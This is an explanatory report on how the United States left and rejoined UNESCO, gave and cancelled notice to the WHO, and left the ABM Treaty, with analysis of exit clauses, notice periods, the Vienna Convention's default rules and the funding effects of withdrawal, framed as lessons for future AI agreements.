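# US withdrawals from UNESCO, the WHO and the ABM Treaty, and what they teach about exit clauses for AI agreements

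## How a state leaves a treaty or an international organisation

The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, twice, and is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. It gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, in 2020, cancelled that notice in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025. It has considered itself a non-member since January 2026, but the WHO has not accepted that it has left. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles, and it has not rejoined.

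Each of these departures depended on rules that had been written, or left out, decades earlier. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need such rules too, in particular an exit clause, which sets out whether, how and when a party may leave.

### Treaties, organisations and depositaries

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main set of rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties, defines a treaty roughly as a written agreement between states under international law. A state becomes a party by ratifying the treaty or by some equivalent act of consent. Some treaties only set duties, as the ABM Treaty did for the United States and the Soviet Union. Others create an international organisation, a body of member states with its own organs, staff and budget. The founding treaty is usually called a constitution, and the Vienna Convention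 covers it like any other treaty, subject to the organisation's own rules. A state therefore leaves UNESCO or the WHO by leaving its founding treaty. In this report, "regime" means a treaty or organisation together with the rules, practices and expectations that have grown up around it.

A treaty between two states ends when one of them leaves, but a treaty with nearly two hundred parties continues among the rest. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it normally continues even if membership drops below the number that first brought it into force. A state that leaves UNESCO can therefore rejoin later, whereas a US president who regretted leaving the ABM Treaty would have needed Russia's agreement to a new one.

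Most treaties with many parties have a depositary, an office that keeps the original text, receives signatures and notices, checks that they are in proper form and informs the other parties. For the WHO Constitution this is the UN Secretary-General. The depositary must be impartial, and its work is largely clerical. It has no general power to decide whether a state may take the step described in its notice. Under Article 78 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a notice counts as made only when the depositary receives it. Argentina's foreign minister signed a letter of withdrawal from the WHO on 25 February 2025. The UN received it on 17 March, and Argentina counted its year's notice from that date.

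That letter also showed how little a depositary can do when a treaty has no rules on leaving. The UN's chief lawyer replied that the Secretary-General could not determine whether to accept the notice, since the WHO Constitution has no provision on leaving, and would follow whatever the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body of all member states, decided. *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025), a report by the WHO's Director-General, describes the exchange. The UN had no such difficulty with the American letter of the same winter. Its notice to the other parties, *United States of America: Notification of Withdrawal* (2025), went out one day after the letter arrived and gave a date on which the exit "would take effect". The UN could name a date because the United States had attached its own exit terms when it joined.

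Some exits bypass the depositary altogether. UNESCO's members write to its Director-General, and in 2001 the United States wrote directly to Russia.

### Three kinds of exit terms

A member of UNESCO may leave for any reason or none. Under the current edition of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), it sends a notice, and its membership ends on 31 December of the following year. The time between a formal declaration of withdrawal and the day it takes effect is called the notice period. The only other constraint on leaving UNESCO is that the member must still pay any dues it owes.

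To leave the ABM Treaty, a party had to give six months' notice and decide that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. Such provisions, called supreme-interests clauses, are common in arms control. On paper this is a much stricter condition than UNESCO's, but in practice a good deal depends on who decides whether it has been met. The law professor Frederic Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, read the wording as leaving that decision to the departing state alone. The state had to tell the other party which events it had in mind, but the treaty set up no procedure for reviewing that statement.

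Other lawyers disputed how far this discretion went in replies published alongside Kirgis's piece. David Sloss, who had worked on a similar case inside the US government, argued that the question was political and no court could rule on it. Cédric van Assche answered that a court could at least establish whether any extraordinary events had occurred. Van Assche may be right in principle, but in practice it would have been hard to find a court to hear the case, because the United States no longer accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

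A duty to give reasons can still have some effect without a court. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has nearly the same clause, but notice must go to all parties and to the UN Security Council. When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave, Russia, Britain and the United States protested, the Security Council called on it to reconsider, and it did. Sloss recalled that nobody had denied North Korea's legal right to leave. The clause gave the other states a stated reason to dispute and some months in which to do so.

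The WHO Constitution has no exit clause. The founders left it out deliberately, according to Think Global Health (2026), because they assumed that cooperation on health would only deepen. They declared only that a member could leave if it found a later amendment unacceptable. UNESCO's constitution also lacked an exit clause until 1954, when its members added the present one, but the WHO's members have never done the same. The United States is the only WHO member with its own exit terms. It joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current year, and the other members accepted this.

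### The default rules

The Vienna Convention supplies default rules for cases that a treaty does not settle. The simplest, Article 54, allows a party to leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The US used the first route to leave UNESCO and the ABM Treaty. The Convention also allows exit on other grounds, such as a serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances, but it sets strict conditions on them, and no US exit from UNESCO, the WHO or the ABM Treaty rested on them.

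Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, with two exceptions. It may leave if there is proof that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

Argentina gave the WHO twelve months' notice and its government declared the exit complete in March 2026, but whether it had the right to leave is disputed. The argument in its favour is that states join organisations voluntarily, and that the founders' declaration about amendments shows they did not think of membership as perpetual. But the same declaration can count against Argentina, since it suggests that the founders considered exit and allowed it on one ground only. The United States also thought it necessary to reserve a right to withdraw in 1948, which would have been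 pointless if every member already had one. When Soviet-bloc states announced their departure in 1949 and 1950, the WHO refused to recognise it and listed them as "inactive members". Think Global Health reported that in January 2026 the Director-General advised the WHO not to accept Argentina's notice as effective.

In May 2026 the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable for the time being, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Someone has to decide whether the default rule's two open-ended exceptions apply, and the members, who were divided, chose not to.

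Under Article 4, the Convention applies only to treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them. It came into force in 1980, and the UNESCO and WHO constitutions and the ABM Treaty are all older. The United States is also not a party, because it signed in April 1970 but the Senate has never given its consent. The State Department does accept that many of the Convention's provisions are customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law, in a statement quoted in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, took the same view when it used the Convention to identify the rules on leaving the WHO. The Convention's withdrawal rules are therefore relevant to the American cases as custom, but since the State Department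 accepts only "many" provisions as custom, the status of any particular rule is open to dispute.

Until the exit date, Article 68 lets a state take its notice back, so the departing government or its successor can change its mind during the notice period. The United States withdrew its WHO notice on 20 January 2021, in a letter that the UN circulated under the title *United States of America: Withdrawal of Notification of Withdrawal* (2021). It had let its UNESCO notice stand. The Secretary of State's letter of December 1984, reprinted in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1984), explained that a year of watching the organisation had produced no grounds for rescinding the notice.

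After the exit date, Article 70 releases the state from further performance. Rights and obligations that arose while the treaty bound it survive, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. A state that leaves an organisation with dues therefore still owes any it has not paid, and UNESCO's constitution expressly provides for this. The rule preserves much less under an arms-control treaty, because a promise not to build something ends on the exit date and leaves no debt.

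### Dues, gifts and debts

International organisations receive two kinds of funding, and an exit affects each differently. Assessed contributions are members' dues, set by an agreed scale. A state takes on the legal duty to pay them when it joins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). Voluntary contributions are money that a government gives beyond its dues, usually for purposes it chooses, and it can stop giving at any time.

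A hypothetical agency has an assessed budget of $500 million a year. One member's share is 22%, the same as the US share of the UN's regular budget, so it owes $110 million a year. It also gives $200 million a year for a vaccination campaign it cares about. On 1 January it gives twelve months' notice and stops all payments.

- Over the year the agency receives $310 million less than it had planned on.
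- On the exit date it has a legal claim to $110 million, plus any older arrears (assessed contributions that are due and unpaid).
- For the missing $200 million it has no claim, unless the member had signed a binding grant agreement.

A notice period protects only about a third of this member's money, and even that third is money the member owes but may not pay. The more an agency depends on voluntary contributions, the less its exit terms can protect its funding.

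A member can also stop paying its dues without leaving. The usual penalty is the loss of its vote, which at the UN General Assembly can follow once arrears reach the amount due for the previous two years. At the 2025 budget of $3.72 billion, the US share is about $818 million a year, so the threshold would be about $1.64 billion. The Congressional Research Service put unpaid US dues to the regular budget at $1.5 billion in October 2025, close to that threshold, though the US had given no notice of leaving the UN.

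### The three regimes in dates

The table lists every US notice of withdrawal from the three regimes. "Re-entry" means that a state returned to a treaty or organisation it had left, or cancelled its notice before the notice took effect.

| Regime | US joined | Notice | Effect | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, first exit | 1946 | 1983 | 31 December 1984 | 2003 |
| UNESCO, second exit | 2003 (rejoined) | 2017 | 31 December 2018 | 2023 |
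| UNESCO, third exit | 2023 (rejoined) | 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | None |
| WHO, first notice | 21 June 1948 | 6 July 2020 | None; it was due on 6 July 2021 | 20 January 2021, by cancelling the notice |
| WHO, second notice | 21 June 1948 | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 according to Washington; not accepted by the WHO | None |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | None |

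The ABM Treaty saw no return of any kind, so it is a case of exit and not of a cycle.

Sources disagree on whether the United States is still a member of the WHO. Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health Kennedy (2026) announced in a *Joint Statement* on 22 January that the country had withdrawn. A standing note on the WHO's website describes the US notification of withdrawal as "pending consideration" by its governing bodies. The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*, lists US membership as terminated. This is weak evidence that the withdrawal took effect, because the same list also gives termination dates for the Soviet-bloc states whose exits the WHO never recognised.

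Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former chief lawyer, says in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) that the United States had not met the terms it set for itself in 1948, so the WHO considers it a member until it pays the dues it owes. In May 2026 a committee of the Assembly agreed, without debate, to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the dues are still unpaid, a penalty that applies only to members.

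## UNESCO: two exits, two returns and a third departure

UNESCO's exit clause fixes the dates on which the United States left, so nobody disputes them. The arguments have been about how much money a departing member still owes and what UNESCO can do about a member that stops paying but stays.

### Article II(6) and its calendar

Like the UN Charter, UNESCO's original constitution had no exit clause. The Charter's drafters held that members had a duty to keep cooperating, but added that the UN would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to leave. UNESCO's founders apparently took a similar view, according to the Director-General's 1985 report on the American exit, reprinted in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*.

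In December 1952 Poland announced that it was leaving, complaining that UNESCO was becoming a "docile instrument of the cold war". Hungary and Czechoslovakia followed within eight weeks. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, called the complaints unfounded and asked the three governments to reconsider. In July 1953 it also asked for a draft exit clause. All three returned in 1954, the year the clause passed, and had to pay dues for their time away.

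The first draft let a member leave one year after the Director-General received its notice. Belgium proposed the wording that UNESCO still uses in Article II(6), under which a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice. The notice period therefore ranges from 365 days for a notice dated 31 December to 729 days for one dated 1 January, plus a day if the period includes 29 February.

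| US notice | Exit date | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 1983 | 31 December 1984 | 366 + 3 = 369 days |
| 12 October 2017 | 31 December 2018 | 365 + 80 = 445 days |
| 22 July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | 365 + 162 = 527 days |

The first of these was close to the shortest notice the clause allows. (An editor's note to the 1984 documents dates the letter 29 December, which would make the notice 368 days.) If Secretary of State George Shultz had sent the letter four days later, the United States would have remained a member until the end of 1985.

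Belgium's wording has made a difference at least once. Indonesia gave notice on 12 February 1965, in protest at Malaysia's election to the UN Security Council, and withdrew the notice on 30 July 1966. Under the original draft, its membership would have ended in February 1966. Because of the longer wait, Indonesia never lost its membership.

In 1995 the General Conference voted to replace the calendar rule with a flat 24-month notice period. Two-thirds of the members must accept the change before it takes effect, and the 2022 edition of UNESCO's constitution lists it as still not in force. A 24-month period would have moved the American exits to December 1985, October 2019 and July 2027. Each date falls within the same presidency as the notice, so even a two-year wait would not have left the decision to a successor.

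### The complaints of 1983

*UNESCO Membership* (Bite and McHugh, 2003), written for Congress, sets out the Reagan administration's three main complaints. The administration thought UNESCO had become politicised, above all in its treatment of Israel and in efforts to put collective rights ahead of individual ones. It objected to the "New World Information and Communications Order", a campaign by developing countries against the dominance of Western news agencies. Some proposals under that name would have licensed journalists or set codes of conduct for them, though UNESCO never adopted any. The administration also wanted UNESCO to stop increasing its spending.

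The budget dispute was over small sums. The United States and five allies proposed $360.6 million for 1984 and 1985 together, and the General Conference approved $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1. US dues came to about 23% of that budget, so the disputed $13.8 million would have cost Washington roughly $1.6 million a year. The two sides also disagreed about whether the budget was growing. The administration put real growth at 3.8% to 5.5%, while Director-General Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, using different currencies and base years, calculated a fall of 13%.

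Control was probably the larger issue. By the State Department's count, the countries that abstained or voted against the growth rate at a special session in 1982 paid 85% of UNESCO's dues. Each member has one vote, whatever it pays. A large payer that keeps losing votes can try to persuade the others, withhold its money or leave.

Congress had already tried withholding money. After the General Conference passed three resolutions against Israel in 1974, it stopped US payments until the president could certify that UNESCO had changed course. In 1976 Congress paid $3.5 million, the minimum needed to keep the American vote. Israel joined UNESCO's European group that year, which ended its isolation in the organization, although two resolutions condemning it stayed in force. President Ford certified the change, and Congress paid off the debt in stages.

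The notice period gave both sides all of 1984 to bargain. The State Department appointed a panel of 13 to watch for changes. In May M'Bow offered to let an American deputy fill some posts and set up five working groups on matters such as duplicated programmes and budgeting. The Executive Board, a smaller body of elected members, formed a committee on reform and recommended zero growth for 1986 and 1987. The American panel reported in November that UNESCO had taken concrete steps but had not changed in substance. Assistant Secretary of State Gregory Newell pointed out that nobody had created a mechanism to carry out the committee's recommendations. The zero-growth resolution also allowed 2% growth, and Western states had won no new protection against being outvoted.

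Britain gave notice on 5 December 1984, although it acknowledged progress that year. It left on 31 December 1985 and returned in 1997. Singapore also left at the end of 1985 and did not return until 2007. The other large Western contributors remained.

### Who owes for the second year of a budget

UNESCO budgets in two-year periods, and the US left in the middle of one. US dues were $43.1 million for each of 1984 and 1985, and UNESCO had already planned to spend both payments. Article II(6) preserves the obligations a member owes on the day it leaves, but does not specify whether these include dues for the second year of a budget period. M'Bow put the question to four lawyers, who split three to one.

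The majority argued that the General Conference creates the debt when it adopts a two-year budget and divides the cost among the members. In their view, collecting the money in two instalments only gives members more time to pay. They relied on a 1962 opinion in which the International Court of Justice read a nearly identical clause of the UN Charter the same way.

The fourth lawyer replied that dues come from membership and end with it. UNESCO may add supplementary spending to a budget after adopting it, so a state that still owed dues after leaving could owe more than it had agreed to as a member.

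Both sides also claimed support from the debates of 1954. The American delegation had proposed that a departing member pay for the entire budget period, a rule that would have cost the United States $43 million thirty years later, but it withdrew the proposal. The dissenter took this to mean that members had rejected the idea. The majority thought the delegation had dropped it as unnecessary, because UNESCO's legal adviser had just told the meeting that the existing rules already required full payment. The surviving record is too sparse to show which reading is correct.

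In his December 1984 letter, Shultz claimed that UNESCO owed the United States money. Bite and McHugh report that, after a long argument, UNESCO accepted a final $25.4 million, less than one year's dues, as full payment. South Africa had paid for its whole last budget period before it left, while Portugal paid for its own only in 1974, after it had rejoined. Their dues were far smaller, with South Africa's under $75,000 a year.

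The Executive Board decided that the remaining members' dues should not rise to fill the gap. It asked for early payment of arrears, voluntary contributions and a public appeal, and told M'Bow to cut spending on staff. The Board had reason to expect little from voluntary contributions. While the United States was out of the International Labour Organization from 1977 to 1980, dozens of governments gave about $6.5 million, and the organisation cut its programme by $36.6 million, or more than a fifth.

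The United States stayed involved in UNESCO's work after it withdrew. It kept an observer mission in Paris. It also remained a party to separate treaties concluded under UNESCO's auspices, including the World Heritage Convention, and could still sit on that treaty's committee. M'Bow complained in his report that a state in this position would benefit from UNESCO staff's work on those treaties without paying for it, and nothing in the treaties prevented this.

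### Did leaving produce the reforms?

UNESCO changed while the United States was away. Federico Mayor of Spain replaced M'Bow in 1987 and set out to reform management. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 1993 that members, managers and staff had shown commitment to the reforms. Koichiro Matsuura of Japan, who took over in 1999, went much further. He dismissed all the special advisers, abolished half the divisions and half the senior posts, and cut total staff by a quarter.

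The political scientists Christina Cottiero and Stephan Haggard take this history as evidence that pressure can work. In *Here We Go Again* (2025), they write that the United States has secured some reforms during past cuts and that UNESCO reformed its management after the 1984 exit. The Heritage Foundation, an early and harsh critic of UNESCO, judged in 2001 that the organization was much closer to American positions after 16 years without the United States than it had been in 1984. Heritage still opposed rejoining because it thought the benefits did not justify the dues.

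The timing fits this account best for the year of notice. M'Bow made his proposals within five months of Shultz's letter, and it is hard to believe he would have made them otherwise. But he was responding to the threat to leave, when Washington could still change its mind. The link to the later reforms is much weaker. The deepest cuts came 15 years after the exit, under the second Director-General to follow M'Bow. In April 1990, more than five years after the US left, the State Department still thought it was too early even to reopen the question of membership.

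Other things had changed as well. The quarrel over the press lost much of its force as the Cold War ended, and in 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, blamed his own country for an "exaggerated ideological approach" that had undermined tolerance at UNESCO. The Reagan administration was also pressing for zero growth at every UN agency, including those it stayed in. Exit may have helped, since UNESCO had to economise after losing nearly a quarter of its dues. But we cannot know what UNESCO would have done if the United States had stayed and merely stopped paying, and the episode of 1974 to 1976 suggests that withholding dues alone could win some concessions.

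The date of the return is not strong evidence of reform either. In June 1993 the State Department recommended rejoining. President Clinton told UNESCO in 1995 that it had made great strides but that the American budget did not allow a return. President George W. Bush announced the return in September 2002, in the speech in which he sought UN support against Iraq. A Senate committee struck out the $71.4 million he had requested for it, saying that UNESCO had not reformed. In March 2003 the General Accounting Office described the latest reforms as being at an early stage. The United States still rejoined on 1 October 2003 and won a seat on the Executive Board nine days later.

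### How two American laws stopped the money in 2011

The next break began without a notice of withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017) describes the two laws that caused it. A 1990 law forbids US funding for any UN body that admits the Palestine Liberation Organization as a member, and a 1994 law extends the ban to any UN body that gives full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood.

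In 2011 the General Conference admitted Palestine over the Obama administration's opposition. The administration wanted to stay in UNESCO and keep paying, but the laws now barred payment. It asked Congress for the power to waive them, and Congress did not grant it. The laws had failed to deter the other members, whose vote triggered a penalty that the president could not lift.

The United States was then paying about $80 million a year, or 22% of all dues. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, puts the immediate loss at about $75 million in 2011, including a smaller sum withheld by Israel. UNESCO then cut about $188 million, or 29%, from its budget for 2012 and 2013, reducing staff and postponing or cancelling activities. A notice period did not protect UNESCO from the loss, because it delays only the end of membership,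 and the United States had stopped paying while still a member.

Under UNESCO's constitution, a member cannot vote in the General Conference if it owes more than its dues for the current and previous years combined. For the United States, that limit was about $160 million. It lost its vote when the General Conference next met, in November 2013, because it had missed payments for 2011, 2012 and 2013, totaling about $235 million. The General Conference may make an exception if a state cannot pay for reasons beyond its control, but a government would have some trouble arguing that when its own legislature has forbidden payment.

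The penalty did not get the United States to resume paying. The country still had a mission in Paris, the right to speak and, in 2017, a seat on the Executive Board. (UNESCO's current constitution makes states with arrears this large ineligible for the board unless the General Conference excuses them.) The debt grew by a year's dues every January and had passed $550 million by October 2017.

### Out in 2018, back in 2023

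When the Trump administration gave notice on 12 October 2017, its reasons included "mounting arrears", the need for reform and what it called anti-Israel bias. That July, UNESCO had put the Old City of Hebron on the World Heritage List and associated it with Palestine. American law had created the arrears that the administration now gave as a reason for leaving. This made some practical sense, because a state that will not pay can stop its debt from growing only by ending its membership. Israel also left and has not returned.

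This exit cost UNESCO almost no cash, since the United States had stopped paying seven years earlier. Its effect appears in the official budget, shown here in figures that Goitsemang collected from UNESCO's budget documents. All sums are in millions of dollars and cover two years.

| Budget period | Members' dues | Voluntary contributions | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 653.0 | 462.8 | Stopped paying in 2011 |
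| 2012–13 | 653.0 | 540.8 | Member, not paying |
| 2014–15 | 653.0 | 402.4 | Member, not paying |
| 2016–17 | 667.0 | 392.0 | Member, not paying; notice in October 2017 |
| 2018–19 | 595.2 | 600.2 | Left at the end of 2018 |
| 2020–21 | 534.6 | 767.6 | Outside |
| 2022–23 | 534.6 | 886.0 | Back from July 2023 |
| 2024–25 | 685.4 | 1,089.7 | Member; notice in July 2025 |

From 2012 to 2017, more than a fifth of UNESCO's budget was money that nobody expected it to receive. UNESCO reduced the budget to what the remaining members would pay only after the 2017 notice of withdrawal, and did so in two steps. In that narrow respect, a declared exit was easier to plan for than a member that did not pay. UNESCO also took years to find other money. The table shows that voluntary contributions rose at first, then fell below their 2010–11 level for four years, and grew strongly only from 2018.

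In December 2022 Congress gave President Biden the power to waive the two funding laws for UNESCO, a power it had denied President Obama. The argument that persuaded enough members was largely about China, whose influence at UNESCO had grown while the United States was absent. Cottiero and Haggard note that China was the largest contributor to the regular budget by 2020. The United States rejoined on 10 July 2023. UNESCO's constitution does not allow the other members to refuse, because UN members have a right to join.

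The United States promised to repay what it owed for 2011 to 2018. Goitsemang puts the sum at about $611.8 million, while news reports in 2023 usually put it at $619 million. The repayment period ends with the year of the exit, although the budget period ran through 2019. Nobody seems to have revived the 1985 majority opinion, under which the United States would have owed for 2019 as well.

The repayment plan depended on many years of agreement in Washington. The Biden administration asked Congress for $150 million in the 2024 budget to cover current dues and start repaying a debt of more than $600 million, according to Ozimek (2025). Current dues were about $75 million a year, which left about the same amount for the debt. At that rate the last payment would have come in 2032, after two more presidential elections.

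It is unclear how much the United States repaid, because a budget request doesn't show what was paid. Even if Congress had granted the same sum for 2025, the two years would have covered only about a quarter of the debt before the Trump administration gave notice again. In July 2025 China's foreign ministry complained that the United States had not paid its arrears for a long time. China is a rival with an interest in saying so, but its complaint is hard to reconcile with steady repayment.

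### The notice of July 2025

The United States gave its third notice of withdrawal on 22 July 2025, two years and twelve days after it rejoined. Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reports that, according to the State Department, the country will remain a full member until 31 December 2026. In its statement, Washington accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes". It called the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health, education and the environment, a "globalist, ideological agenda". It also objected again to Palestine's admission, which it blamed for anti-Israel rhetoric at the UN.

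Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, replied that the reasons were the same as seven years earlier, although the situation had since changed profoundly. Dawn quoted her as saying that political tensions had receded, and UNESCO officials added that Israel and the Palestinians had both agreed to all the relevant texts of the past eight years. Azoulay also pointed to UNESCO's Holocaust education, which American institutions such as the Holocaust Memorial Museum had praised.

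If she was right, a reform-minded member should have been more satisfied in 2025 than in 2017. But no management reform could resolve the American complaint about the admission of Palestine, which the other members had no wish to reverse. Another complaint was about goals that the whole UN had adopted. Diplomats in Paris thought the departure was inevitable simply because President Biden had brought the country back. In 1984 Washington had at least appointed a panel to watch for improvement during the notice period. The 2025 statement was about UNESCO's purposes more than its performance, and it is not obvious what UNESCO could have offered in the 527 days of notice.

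### Is the American share 22% or 8%?

UNESCO also responded that it could now manage without the money. In UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025), Azoulay said that the United States provided only 8% of UNESCO's budget and that the organisation was better protected than before. Accounts of the withdrawal often compare the 8% with the 22% of 2011, which makes American funding appear to have fallen by almost two-thirds.

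The United States still owed 22% of members' dues in 2025, as it had in 2011. For 2024–25, its share was $150.8 million out of $685.4 million. That was 8% of UNESCO's total budget for those two years, about $1,888 million, which also included voluntary contributions and smaller funds.

The same sum for 2010–11 gives $143.7 million in American dues out of about $1,116 million, or 13%. On a like-for-like basis, then, the share fell from about 13% to 8%. American dues did not fall at all. They became a smaller part of the whole because voluntary contributions more than doubled. (Both calculations leave out any voluntary American gifts.)

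UNESCO's wider funding base protects some parts of the organization much better than others. Goitsemang reports that donors tie about 85% of voluntary contributions to particular purposes, so most of that money cannot simply replace lost dues. Dues pay for permanent staff and the duties that members have agreed on. Managers admitted to the inspectors that donor money was already covering some of those costs, and the report warns that UNESCO could become a "project factory" serving donors' preferences. China now pays 19% of the dues, so UNESCO depends heavily on two members instead of one.

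UNESCO's General Conference set a ceiling of $610 million for the 2026–27 budget and asked for a second spending plan of $534.6 million in case the withdrawing states did not pay their dues for 2026. UNESCO's ocean science commission, the IOC, had to plan for both. The two totals differ by $75.4 million, which is one year of American dues at the 2024–25 level. The $610 million ceiling is lower than the previous budget of $685.4 million by the same amount, and the $534.6 million plan would return UNESCO to its budget level from 2020 to 2023.

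The higher figure therefore appears to be based on the United States paying for 2026 and owing nothing for 2027, although its exit again falls in the middle of a two-year budget. In practice, UNESCO seems to have adopted the view of the lone dissenter in 1985. The 1995 amendment would have put much the same rule into the constitution by charging a departing member only for the time it belonged.

The budget of UNESCO's ocean commission (IOC) falls 13% from the previous one under the ceiling and 23% under the lower plan. IOC slides show staff spending of $12.4 million in both plans, with $6 million for everything else under the ceiling and $3.8 million under the lower plan. If the United States does not pay for 2026, the whole difference therefore comes out of the commission's activities. Keeping staff spending the same in both plans is consistent with UNESCO's statement in July 2025 that it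 planned no layoffs, reported in Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO*.

Other members were more worried than Azoulay about the loss. Financial strain dominated the last Executive Board session of her term, where the 2026–27 budget was a main point of dispute, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board*. Goitsemang expects the exit to destabilise the budget and to affect programmes in education, heritage and freedom of expression. The report also faults UNESCO for lacking a systematic way to budget for such losses, even though large members have stopped paying, left and returned often enough for the organisation to expect it.

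Withdrawal also hurts Washington politically. Cottiero and Haggard argue that each American absence gives China more room to shape UNESCO's decisions, from heritage listings to standards for AI in schools. They have good evidence that China has gained influence, but they do not show how much of that influence it would have gained anyway as its dues rose with its economy.

The United States could still cancel its notice before 31 December 2026, as Indonesia did in 1966, though its stated reasons suggest it is unlikely to. After it leaves, it will still owe whatever remains of its old debt and any unpaid dues from its latest period of membership. UNESCO penalizes nonpayment mainly by taking away a member's vote, which the United States will no longer have, so the debt will probably matter again only if a later president wants to return.

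## The WHO: a right to leave with a debt attached

A state that owes money to UNESCO can still leave, but it still owes the money afterwards. Unpaid American dues raise a harder problem at the WHO, because when the United States joined in 1948, it made its right to leave conditional on paying them.

### The terms of 1948

Congress authorised American membership by joint resolution in June 1948. The lack of an exit clause in the WHO Constitution worried Congress, so it wrote one for the United States alone. Under the resolution, the country "reserves its right to withdraw from the Organization on a one-year notice", provided that it meets its financial obligations in full for the organisation's "current fiscal year".

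The proviso was meant to protect the WHO's budget. At a hearing in July 1947, the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that withdrawal would include paying dues for the year in which the United States left, "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements" (quoted in *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in January 2026).

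President Truman accepted the WHO Constitution subject to the joint resolution and enclosed a copy. On 2 July 1948 the first World Health Assembly unanimously recognised the acceptance as valid. The delegates knew that the United States had attached conditions. The British representative told them there was nothing to gain by denying it, according to *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020). Think Global Health reports that some countries argued every member should then have the same right to withdraw.

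In 1948, international law was unsettled on whether a state could attach its own conditions when joining a treaty. The unanimous vote removes most of that doubt for the United States. Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former chief lawyer, wrote in 2020 that the United States was the only member with an "undisputable right of withdrawal", subject to the two conditions. *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (Bosi, 2026) quotes and builds on this judgement.

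The proviso is poorly drafted. A year's notice always runs into a second calendar year, so the "current fiscal year" could be the year of the notice or the year of the exit. The Senate's first draft asked for only 90 days' notice, which would usually have begun and ended in the same year. Just Security suggests this may be why nobody defined the phrase. The proviso also doesn't say whether older debts count.

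The largest gap concerns what happens if the United States does not pay. Payment could be a condition of withdrawal, in which case the United States remains a member until it pays. It could also be a separate duty, in which case the United States can leave without paying but still owes the money.

### Inactive members

The WHO soon faced departures by states that had reserved no right to leave. In 1949 the Soviet Union announced that it was no longer a member, as did Ukraine and Byelorussia, two Soviet republics with their own seats. Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania followed by the end of 1950. Some accounts also include Hungary and Poland, for a total of nine states. The departing governments stopped paying their dues.

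Director-General Brock Chisholm replied that he could not accept the letters as withdrawals. He called the countries that sent them "erring brothers" and said their seats would be waiting. In May 1950 the Assembly resolved that the WHO would always welcome their return to full cooperation. It gave much the same answer that month to the Republic of China, which had also tried to leave and which resumed "active participation" in 1953.

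An "inactive member" of the WHO is a state that stops taking part and pays nothing, but that the organisation still lists as a member. The WHO Constitution does not provide for this status, which exists only in practice.

The Soviet Union announced its return in July 1955, two years after Stalin's death, and the other states of the bloc were back by 1956. They did not have to join again, and the UN's list of parties still dates Russian membership from 24 March 1948. Each returning state paid 5% of its dues for the years it was absent. Think Global Health points out that charging them anything supported the WHO's claim that they had been members throughout.

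The United Nations did something similar with Indonesia, which announced in 1965 that it was leaving both the UN and UNESCO. When it returned, Indonesia paid 10% of its dues for the time away. Secretary-General U Thant explained the discount by saying that the country had received no benefits from membership while it was absent.

Think Global Health credits Chisholm's approach with bringing the Soviet bloc back. Political change in Moscow was probably the larger cause, since a 95% discount was unlikely to bring back a government that still regarded the WHO as hostile. But Chisholm's refusal made the return easy once Moscow wanted it, because the returning states didn't have to apply or win a readmission vote, and they owed only a small sum.

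### The notice of 2020 and its cancellation

President Trump suspended American payments to the WHO on 14 April 2020, accusing it of favouring China and mishandling the new coronavirus. On 18 May he wrote to the Director-General demanding major improvements within 30 days. Eleven days later, he announced that the United States was ending its relationship with the organisation. The UN Secretary-General received formal notice of withdrawal on 6 July.

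The UN at first took the proviso seriously. A spokesperson said on 7 July that the American conditions included a year's notice and full payment of dues, and that the Secretary-General was checking with the WHO whether the United States had met them. In the notice it circulated to other governments a week later, the UN simply stated that the withdrawal "would take effect" on 6 July 2021 under the joint resolution.

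President Biden cancelled the notice on 20 January 2021, with 167 days left to run, so nobody had to decide whether payment was a condition of withdrawal. He had the chance because the notice was sent in the last year of a presidential term, and the one-year notice period included an election and an inauguration. The 2025 notice was sent on the third day of a term, so the year ended under the president who had sent it, and no successor had a chance to cancel it.

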